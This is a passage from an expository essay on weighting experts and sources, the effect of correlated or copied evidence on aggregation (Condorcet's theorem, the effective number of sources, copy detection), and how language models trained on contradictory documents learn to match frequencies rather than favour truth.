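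Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies with 4 to 21 experts each. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test them. Because this was not a fair test, they also computed weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights then had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of 0.001.

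The combined score is again calibration times information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had much narrower ranges, making them about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. Their combined score was 1.44 times that of the equally weighted forecasts, compared with 3.36 times before. In a study of surgical procedures, equal weights did better than performance weights regardless of how many seed questions were used for training.

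Earlier tests gave mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Both tests left out one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives 20%, and the coin lands heads half the time, so the experts deserve equal weight. But if we leave out one tail and weight the experts by how well they predicted the other tosses, the first gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only 32%. The objection is sound, though it comes from the method's inventor and a co-author. Eggstaff and colleagues also found support for performance weights on a measure that the method does not try to optimise. In 74% of 75 million out-of-sample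 predictions, the truth was closer to the median of the performance-weighted forecast than to the median of the equally weighted one.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists who combine forecasts have often found that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones that adapt to past data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the term "forecast combination puzzle" to Stock and Watson, who used it for this finding in 2004.

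Two forecasters with independent errors can show why. Suppose neither is biased, and their average squared errors are 1 and 1.5. If the first gets weight w, the pool has an average squared error of w² + 1.5(1-w)²:

| Weight on the better forecaster | Average squared error of the pool |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 (the best weight) | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.700 |

The best weights reduce the error by only 4% compared with a plain average. An analyst who overestimates the difference between the forecasters and chooses a weight of 0.8 does 12% worse than the plain average.

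Smith and Wallis give essentially this explanation. As *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises it, a simple average can beat estimated weights if the best weights are close to equal. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites Elliott, who calculated how much the best weights could improve on equal ones and found that the gain is often too small to offset the estimation error. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

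If the squared errors in the example were 1 and 9, even badly estimated weights would help. The plain average would have an error of 2.5, and any weight between 0.7 and 0.99 on the better forecaster would cut that by about half or more. Experts in Cooke's panels differ this much or more. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, although these scores are p-values, which exaggerate such differences.

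The two literatures are therefore compatible. Unequal weights help when sources differ greatly and the record is long enough to show it. Otherwise it is safer to start with equal weights and move away from them as evidence accumulates. Berend and Kontorovich's Bayesian formula can make this adjustment if the prior reflects what is typical of similar sources. For example, if each new source is treated as if it had already answered 14 of 20 questions correctly, five correct answers in a row raise its estimated reliability from 70% to only 76%, while fifty raise it to 91%.

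### Judging experts without their expertise

Usually there are no seed questions either. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject the novice can't judge. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

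Goldman thinks that track records may be the best guide to which experts to trust, but someone who can't answer questions in a field apparently can't check an expert's past answers either. He replies that a question can be beyond a novice at one time and easy at another. Only specialists can predict whether there will be an eclipse in a particular city on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether they were right. Similarly, a car owner who could not have found the fault can tell whether the repair worked. Such successes are hard to attribute to luck when there were thousands of possible answers. Checking track records this way works much less well for claims about the causes of a war or the effects of a tax, which may never become easy for a novice to verify.

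A novice who hears two experts argue can rarely judge their premises or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them. Written documents are a poor basis for this test because good prose is easier to produce than good evidence, and the writers may never have had to answer each other.

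Agreement from other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently, since a guru's uncritical followers add nothing to what the guru says. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the institutions consider fundamental. A degree is therefore about as trustworthy as the field that awards it. If some experts have a good track record on questions that anyone can check, it is reasonable to extend some trust to the people they train.

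Interests are often the easiest of the five to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a favourable report from a company deserves less weight than the same report from a disinterested source. Checking for interests helps less when a whole field has a reason to exaggerate its findings, because the disagreeing experts and everyone who might assess them then share the bias.

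Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that novices who try to settle such disputes won't reliably reach better justified judgments. Its argument is strongest for someone with two opinions and no background information. A reader who can look up funding, past predictions and the views of other specialists is better off. Language models can often look these up, but the kinds of source they favour when documents conflict may not be the reliable ones.

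### Disagreement between equals

Suppose two parties seem equally reliable on the evidence, and one of them is the person who has to decide how confident to be. In the restaurant bill example, the two friends now have equally good track records, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. How confident should the first friend be in $43?

Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), and David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), say that she should consider the two answers equally likely to be right. This is the equal weight view, and the argument for it has three premises:

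1. Before doing the sum, she thought that if they disagreed, either of them was equally likely to be right.
2. To decide who made the mistake, she needs grounds that are independent of the disputed calculation.
3. She has no such grounds.

The first premise makes the view narrower than its name suggests. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so they may never have considered each other equally reliable on the subject. The third premise can also fail. If the friend's answer is $450 each, which is more than the whole bill, she can dismiss it because she would have agreed beforehand that anyone who gets an absurd result has probably made a mistake.

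The main dispute is over the second premise. Elga defends it by arguing that rejecting it leads to an absurd result. If a person could favour her own answer in every disagreement, then after many disagreements she could conclude that she was the better calculator without having checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) argues against automatically giving equal weight to both sides of a disagreement. On his total evidence view, people should believe what all their evidence supports. That includes both parties' opinions and the evidence behind those opinions, which still counts even if someone misread it. Suppose two forecasters have the same weather data, and one concludes that the chance of rain is 80% and the other 20%. If equal weight means meeting in the middle, both should move to 50%, whether the data supported 80% or 20%. The data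 would then make no difference once the opinions were known. Kelly concludes that the forecaster who read the data correctly should move less than the other.

Defenders of equal weight can reply that both forecasters feel sure they read the data correctly, so neither can use this advice to tell which of them should change their forecast. The advice does seem unable to guide them, but that doesn't show that the data are irrelevant. Kelly in turn accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence.

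A reader outside the dispute can treat her own reading as one more source with its own reliability. If two equally reliable experts disagree, their reports cancel out. A reader who can follow the evidence and is right 60% of the time on such questions should then be 60% confident in the side she favours. A novice who can't follow the evidence should keep her starting probability. But if the reader is one of the two disputants, her reading is already one of the opinions, so adding it would count it twice.

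### Finding reliable sources without an answer key

When many sources answer many questions, their answers alone may reveal which sources are reliable. Computer scientists call this truth discovery. A typical algorithm starts with equal weights and takes the weighted majority answer to each question as provisionally true. It then scores each source by how often it matches those answers, turns the scores into new weights, and repeats until the weights settle.

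If the sources err independently, there is a sound idea behind this. Let aᵢ = 2pᵢ - 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, and let cᵢⱼ be twice the rate at which sources i and j agree, minus 1. For yes/no questions, independence implies that cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. With three sources, it follows that

a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃

Suppose the first and second sources agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. The formula, which doesn't require any known answers, gives a₁ = 0.8, so the first source is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and the third 60%.

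But a₁ could also be -0.8. The agreement rates would be the same if the sources were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so we have to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance. The same circularity arises when people rate one another. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with them. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% expert on 66% of questions, and so underrate the expert. A judge who is right 40% of the time will agree on 42%, and conclude that the expert is worse than a coin toss.

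Copying does even more damage. Suppose three websites copy their answers from one source that is right 60% of the time, and two independent sites are each right 90% of the time. The three copies win every vote, so the algorithm gives them perfect scores. Each independent site agrees with the winning answer only 58% of the time, so the algorithm rates it barely better than a guess, and repeating the procedure strengthens this error.

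The approach can work when sources depend less on one another. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of several language models from the correlations between their answers, then used these estimates to weight the answers by log-odds. This method performed best in their experiments, ahead of majority voting.

None of this helps when most sources are wrong about the same question. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction was that 75% would. "No" gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

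Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% would answer "yes" if it were, while 65% do when it isn't. The majority says "yes" either way, so the majority answer can't settle the question. But respondents who are unsure which case is true will predict a "yes" share somewhere between 65% and 90%. The actual share of 65% is lower than that, which points to "no". People who know that Harrisburg is the capital also tend to know that others will get it wrong, so their predictions keep the predicted "yes" share high.

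Prelec and colleagues tried the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Ai and colleagues found no such advantage for small groups of language models. In their analysis, the surprisingly popular rule separates the right answer from the wrong ones no better than majority voting, on average. However, they assume in their basic model that the language models' errors are independent, which leaves out questions like the Philadelphia one, where a shared misconception misleads most respondents.

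Documents rarely include a prediction of what other documents will say, but some include something close to one. A page that reads "many people think the capital is Philadelphia, but it is Harrisburg" contains both an answer and a prediction of the popular answer. A page that only names Philadelphia gives no sign that its writer considered Harrisburg. A reader who counts each page as one vote loses that information.

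## How much is agreement worth when sources share an origin?

The weights log(p/(1-p)) give the right total only when sources err independently. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the best-known argument for trusting a majority, depends on the same assumption. In the theorem, each juror has the same probability p > 1/2 of reaching the right verdict, and the votes are independent given whether the defendant is guilty. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a jury of 3, 75% in a jury of 11, and about 98% in a jury of 101.

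### The step that needs independence

A short proof uses the share of jurors who vote correctly. On average this share is p, whether or not the votes are independent. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below one half, so the result depends on how far the share strays from p. For n independent votes, the variance of the share is p(1-p)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In a large jury the share is therefore almost certainly close to p, and so above one half.

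If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the variance is instead

p(1-p) × [1 + (n-1)ρ]/n

which approaches ρp(1-p) rather than zero. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.024, however many jurors vote. Ten independent jurors would already achieve that.

When jurors' votes are correlated, the proof no longer applies, but its conclusion can still be true. Suppose jurors are right 65% of the time in easy cases and 55% of the time in hard ones. Their votes are correlated because they all do better when the case is easy, yet a large enough jury is almost certain to be right in both kinds of case. The conclusion fails when most jurors go wrong together in some cases.

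### One body of evidence, many jurors

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes share an origin. In Condorcet's model, each vote depends directly on the facts, as if every juror had found a separate clue. Real jurors all receive the same evidence, and the law requires them to ignore anything else. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair misleads the whole jury.

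Their model therefore puts the evidence between the facts and the votes. The evidence points to the truth with some probability q, which we can assume is the same for guilty and innocent defendants. Each juror has probability p of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, independently of the other jurors. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence correctly, but it doesn't change whether the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches q.

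With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, a single juror is right 74% of the time, either by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence. The table compares jurors who share evidence with equally reliable jurors who have separate evidence.

| Jurors | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 82% |
| 11 | 96% | 89% |
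| 101 | over 99.99% | 90% |

Dietrich and List illustrate the dependence with an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". Ten wrong votes in a row are strong evidence that the jurors have heard misleading testimony, so the chance that the eleventh juror makes the same mistake is close to 80%. If the votes were independent given the facts, that chance would still be only 26%.

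Shared evidence also limits the credence that a verdict justifies. If the credence in guilt starts at 50%, a unanimous guilty vote from three jurors with shared evidence raises it to 89%, and one from a million jurors raises it to 90%. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means more than 95%, no jury of any size could convict on this evidence. A separate body of evidence would help far more than adding jurors. If two large juries each heard independent evidence of this quality and both voted "guilty", the odds of guilt would be 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

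Unanimity also matters less when jurors share the same evidence than when they are independent. In a very large jury, an 80% vote for "guilty" supports guilt as strongly as a unanimous vote, because either makes it practically certain which way the evidence points. Similarly, fifty reviews of a single clinical trial can establish what the trial found, but they can't correct a fault in how the researchers ran it.

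### How many independent sources is a group worth?

Many groups of sources fall between these extremes because their evidence partly overlaps. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That number has a simple formula when all the sources are equally reliable and equally correlated.

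Suppose k sources estimate the same quantity. Each has an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

v × [1 + (k-1)ρ]/k

The average of n independent sources of the same quality has a variance of v/n. The two are equal when

n = k/[1 + (k-1)ρ]

This is the effective number of sources. The factor [1 + (k-1)ρ] is the one that broke Condorcet's proof.

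| Sources (k) | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

Sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent sources, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth slightly less than two independent ones, which is why Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". Someone with ten such sources gains more from adding one source with unrelated errors than from adding ninety more of the same.

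The formula also gives the factor needed to extremise an average. If the sources' evidence has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the prior is 50%, the correct pooled log-odds for k sources with correlation ρ are the average log-odds multiplied by k/[1 + (k-1)ρ]. Fifty forecasters who all say 70% therefore justify a credence of 84% if their correlation is 0.5.

The formula is exact for Gaussian errors with equal correlations. Clemen and Winkler think the Gaussian case should often be a reasonable approximation in practice, but it can be badly wrong for yes/no answers. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers both kinds of data and reports some surprising effects of dependence, and a small example shows how one can arise. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time. On half of all questions the sources repeat a single shared answer, and on the other half they answer independently,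 so the correlation between any two is 0.5. Starting from 50%, agreement among three sources justifies a credence of 86%. Agreement among ten justifies only 82%, whereas the formula would give 93%. Ten independent sources with this accuracy would rarely all agree, so their agreement suggests that they shared an answer on this question.

### Does a follower's agreement count?

Philosophers have debated the extreme case, in which one person simply adopts another's view. Goldman's point that a guru's uncritical followers add nothing rests on a calculation for two people, X and Y, who both affirm a claim H. The odds of H change by the product of two ratios:

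P(X affirms H | H true) / P(X affirms H | H false)

P(Y agrees | X affirms H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X affirms H, H false)

The upper ratio is the effect of X's opinion alone. The lower ratio equals 1 if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, and Y's agreement then leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Even someone who adopts only 40% of X's opinions adds nothing if they adopt them regardless of whether they are true.

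Y's agreement with X counts as evidence if Y would have caught some of X's mistakes. Suppose X is right 80% of the time and the starting credence is 50%. If Y copies X blindly, their agreement justifies a credence of 80%. If Y checks X's answer, always accepts it when it is right, and corrects half of the mistakes, Y is twice as likely to agree when X is right as when X is wrong (1/0.5 = 2), and the credence rises to 89%. If Y works independently and is as reliable as X, the credence rises to 94%. On the log-odds scale, the checker's agreement is worth half as much as the independent source's.

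In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt explain Coady's main counterexample in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know a good deal about meteorologists even if they know nothing about the weather. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, someone who doesn't know her has more reason to believe the forecast, even though none of those people has checked it.

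Suppose, for example, that a stranger thinks the meteorologist is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. Given only her forecast, the stranger should be 70% confident in it. The stranger then learns that a neighbour relies on her, and that this neighbour relies on 80% of experts but only 20% of guessers. The probability that she is an expert rises to 80%, so the stranger should now be 82% confident in her forecast.

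Coady is right that the neighbour's agreement matters here, but the example is compatible with Goldman's formula. From the stranger's point of view, the neighbour is more likely to agree with a true forecast than with a false one, because true forecasts come more often from experts. The lower ratio is therefore about 1.95 rather than 1. The example shows that people who seem to be just followers may still provide evidence about the person they follow. However many such neighbours agree, though, they can only convince the stranger that the meteorologist is an expert, so the stranger's credence in the forecast can't rise above 90%.

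Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that the principle of discounting dependent opinions is unnecessary among epistemic peers, meaning people with equally good evidence and reasoning. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument using a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad thought about Beth's reliability or checked her answer, his dependence is what Lackey calls autonomous, and his agreement adds some support. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds none, but Lackey says this is because he was irrational and therefore not Beth's peer.

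Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. The millions of opinions count as one because people who apply the same method without error are bound to agree, even if they have never met.

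This seems to me to decisively refute the general claim that agreement between dependent sources never needs to be discounted, though Lackey is right that thoughtful copying can add support. The case also shows that sources can depend on each other without any contact. Two laboratories that use the same faulty test kit will make the same mistakes even if neither has heard of the other.

Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. An opinion can also depend completely on a group of others. In one of his examples, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority's answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her opinion adds nothing for someone who already knows all three of theirs. Likewise, a review article that only counts the results of three trials adds nothing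 for a reader who has already taken those trials into account, though it is an excellent source for someone who reads nothing else.

When nobody knows how documents are related, it seems safer not to assume they are independent, because so much published text draws on other published text. Goldman took a similar view of experts. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that one may treat experts as independent without evidence to the contrary, but Goldman disagreed because people in the same field so often learn from the same teachers and colleagues.

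### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studies what happens when software produces the extra reports. A system that sends one document to several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) gets back several reports, which can look like separate confirmation. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many. Bara calls a new report Z an epistemic Sybil, relative to the reports R that a system already has, if

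I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown fact, and the left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows R can expect to learn about Θ from Z. The definition doesn't depend on wording or authorship, so a freshly written report with its own arguments can be a Sybil, and a report that matches an earlier one word for word may be independent confirmation.

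Bara then proves that no rule that sees only the reports can always tell these cases apart. Let two reports both affirm a claim that starts at 50%, and let each be right with probability p. There are two possibilities:

- One report is a copy of the other, so the right credence is p.
- The reports are independent, so the right credence is p²/[p² + (1-p)²].

With p = 0.7, these are 70% and 84.5%. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which can't be right in both. Its best answer is 77%, halfway between them, which is wrong by about 7 percentage points in either case. Choosing the answer at random doesn't reduce the expected error. The error remains even though p is known, so it isn't caused by uncertainty about how reliable the sources are.

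The proof implies that any rule that always ignores copies will sometimes ignore real confirmation, unless it uses information beyond the reports themselves. A reader without such information can still estimate how often reports are copied. If experience suggests that half of all such pairs are copies, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 75% when both reports affirm the claim. That is too high for copies and too low for independent reports, but it will be calibrated across many such pairs.

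Bara also warns against the opposite mistake of counting everything from one source only once. By a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, reports derived from a document can't contain more information about the facts than the document does. But a single report may miss part of what is there, and another reading can recover some of it. In Bara's Gaussian model, the document has an error variance of σ² and each reading adds an independent error of variance ν². The average of m readings then has an error variance of

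σ² + ν²/m

More readings shrink only the second term. This model gives the same effective-number formula as before, where the correlation ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²) is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document. If errors in reading the document are also correlated, with correlation γ, the variance can't fall below σ² + γν².

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

To test these predictions, Bara collected more than 20,000 responses from a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it could not have learned the figures in training. Each memo gave the revenue of one business segment directly and described two others through percentages, and the model had to work out the total. The totals implied by the memos deviated at random from the companies' true revenue, as imperfect evidence would. Bara then combined the model's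 estimates with several formulas and checked how often the resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue.

The naive formula treated every estimate as independent. With one estimate per company, its intervals contained the truth 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that rate fell to 26.3% because the intervals were far too narrow. A formula that allowed for the shared memo kept the rate between 85% and 94%.

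Bara also kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied how many independent memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, the naive intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the formula that allowed for shared origin. When each estimate had its own memo, both formulas' intervals did so 92.7% of the time. The naive formula therefore went wrong because the estimates shared a memo, not because there were 16 of them.

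The remaining shortfall, down to 85%, arose because the formula assumed that the model made fresh mistakes each time it read a memo, but the model often repeated old ones. On separate data, Bara estimated the correlation between these reading errors at 0.719. Using that figure in the formula brought the intervals to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to try this correction only after the simpler formula had failed, so its success is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

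Combining Bara's estimates of the two kinds of error gives a total correlation of about 0.81 between reports on the same memo. At that correlation, 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones by the effective-number formula. Asking one model to read the same document repeatedly is therefore a poor way to gain confidence, at least for tasks like this one. The experiment used formulas to combine the reports, so it did not test whether a model that reads several reports of shared origin would discount them itself.

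In another test, Bara examined a common defence, which is to group reports with similar text and count each group once. Bara gave the grouping program four reports per company, based on either one memo or four. A separate program had replaced the explanation in each report with template text, making the four explanations either similar or dissimilar in wording, and had left the estimates unchanged. Dissimilar wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

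Changing the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. At every setting, the program either separated at least 84.6% of the pairs that came from the same memo or merged at least that share of the pairs that came from different memos. Grouping by wording can therefore fail completely, but this test doesn't measure how often it fails in practice. The templates were deliberately written to carry no trace of the memo behind them. Real copies often keep distinctive phrases, citations or mistakes, which a more careful comparison could use to identify a shared source.

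Records of where each report came from are better evidence of shared origin than wording is. But Bara points out that two datasets with separate origins may sample the same population, and that people who want to seem independent can hide what they copied. A language model that summarises a report may also correct it from stored knowledge, adding information that the original lacked. When the amount of overlap is unknown, engineers can use methods such as Covariance Intersection, which combines estimates without overstating their precision, however correlated they are.

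### Detecting copies from shared errors

Bara's proof concerns two reports on a single question. Across many questions, copying often shows in how frequently the sources agree. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions agree on 58% of them, while a source and its copy agree on all of them.

High agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, since two very accurate sources also agree most of the time. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, because a question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones, so independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues used this idea in 2009 to detect copying between data sources. Mapmakers and publishers of reference works have long used a similar method, planting false entries to catch copyists.

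A simple version of the calculation shows how much more a shared mistake reveals about copying than a shared correct answer does. It assumes that two sources are each right 80% of the time and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Either the sources work independently, or one copies 80% of its answers from the other and works out the rest itself.

| Result on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
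|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.640 | 0.768 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | multiplied by 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | divided by 5 |

Suppose two sources agree on 19 of 20 questions, and the probability of copying was 1% before we compared their answers. If all 19 shared answers are right, that probability rises to only 6%, but if three of them are wrong, it rises above 99.9%.

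Using shared mistakes to detect copying requires some questions with known answers. Otherwise, if copies outnumber independent sources, their shared mistakes may be taken for correct answers. Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence when there are few ways to be wrong. On yes/no questions, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 40. Independent sources can also give the same wrong answer because of a popular misconception, such as the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

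Even a reliable finding that one source generally copies from another gives only a probability that their reports of a particular claim share an origin. A newspaper that usually reprints agency stories may have sent its own reporter this time, and one that usually does its own reporting may have relied on the agency.

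## What does training on contradictory documents teach a model to believe?

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, has no step for checking where a document's claims came from, as a careful reader can do by asking where two newspapers got their story. What the model learns from contradictory documents therefore depends first on which prediction the loss function rewards.

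### The prediction that minimises the loss

In the earlier bridge example, the best prediction matched the share of documents that gave each date, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose 100 training documents answer the same question in otherwise identical text. Eighty give answer A and twenty give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average loss is

-0.8 ln q - 0.2 ln(1-q)

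The slope of this curve is zero where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1-q), which gives q = 0.8. The average loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.99. Certainty in A would make the loss infinite, because some documents say B. With more than two answers, the best prediction for each is still its share of the documents, and a model that predicts this way is frequency-matching.

Like the Brier score, this loss is strictly proper, but it scores forecasts of text.

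The result is also a linear pool. If source i wrote nᵢ of the N documents, and a share aᵢ of them answer A, then

prediction for A = (n₁/N)a₁ + (n₂/N)a₂ + ...

Each source's weight is its share of the documents. A press release that sixty websites reprint gets sixty times the weight of a specialist's only paper. The pool also averages what writers state, which may differ from what they believe. A writer who is 60% sure of A but always writes "A" is counted as giving A a probability of 1.

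In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish a distribution over words from a distribution over events. The two match only if writers mention events in proportion to how often they happen, and writers don't do this. For example, earlier research found that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because few people write that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state a probability in its answer instead of reading one off its token probabilities. They also note that later training, which rewards individual answers, favours putting all the probability on the best answer.

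The figure of 0.8 applies if nothing else in the text distinguishes the documents. Suppose 70 of them are forum posts, of which 68 say A, and 30 are journal articles, of which only 12 do. The best prediction is then about 97% for A in a forum post and 40% in a journal article. If a prompt leaves the type of document uncertain, the best prediction is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each type is. That average is 91% if the wording of a question makes a forum post 90% likely, and 46% if it makes a journal article 90% likely. The same training documents can therefore lead a model to give A very different probabilities, depending on how a user words the question.

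Real models also fall short of the best prediction, especially on rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that models answered a question more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned the people or things in both the question and its answer, with evidence that the relationship was causal. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge. A view found in only a handful of documents may therefore get even less weight than its share of the text.

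### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

If a model only matched frequencies, it would give the same probability to a true answer and a false one that appeared equally often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

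In one version of the training data, the errors were random. A solution might go wrong at one step and end in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, the errors were coherent, meaning every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Researchers usually test models trained on contradictory documents by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows why this test overstates how much a model favors correct solutions if it only matches their frequency in the training data. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct and that errors come in twelve equally likely forms, but can't predict which error it will see. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. The correct solution is therefore twelve times as probable as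 any single error, even though the model gives correct and incorrect solutions the same total probability.

He therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors his program could have produced and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution beats the one in the data | Random errors: correct solution's share of probability | Coherent errors: correct solution's share |
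|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

The last column covers only solutions of equal length, because shorter strings tend to get more probability.

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 9-percentage-point advantage over random errors, while the pairwise test suggests 37. The low shares for smaller models don't show a preference for errors, because these models also gave probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, each shown with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the advantage was again about 9 points at the largest size and already visible at 12 million parameters.

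The correct solution had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any of these sizes. The contrast with random errors persisted in larger models of a different design, with up to 3 billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 54% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a coherent false rule.

Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because a correct rule describes the data more compactly than a collection of unrelated errors. He tested this in two experiments, and neither supported it. In one, the false rule relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so if models preferred compactness, the correct solution's share should have risen as the table grew. It was instead 56%, 52%, 53% and 51%. The revised paper keeps compression only as a motivation and withdraws three claims from the first version.

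Whether the model could predict the error did matter. When one visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. The correct solution still got more probability than the particular wrong answer in the data, and its lower share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic. The result for coherent rules also has an unexplained exception. A rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem lost to the correct solution, which had a share of 56% at 86 million parameters.

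Krestnikov also varied the proportions. With a coherent false rule, the smallest model followed the majority:

| Correct : false solutions | Problems on which the false solution got more probability |
|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 53% |
| 40 : 60 | 72% |
| 30 : 70 | 85% |
| 20 : 80 | 90% |

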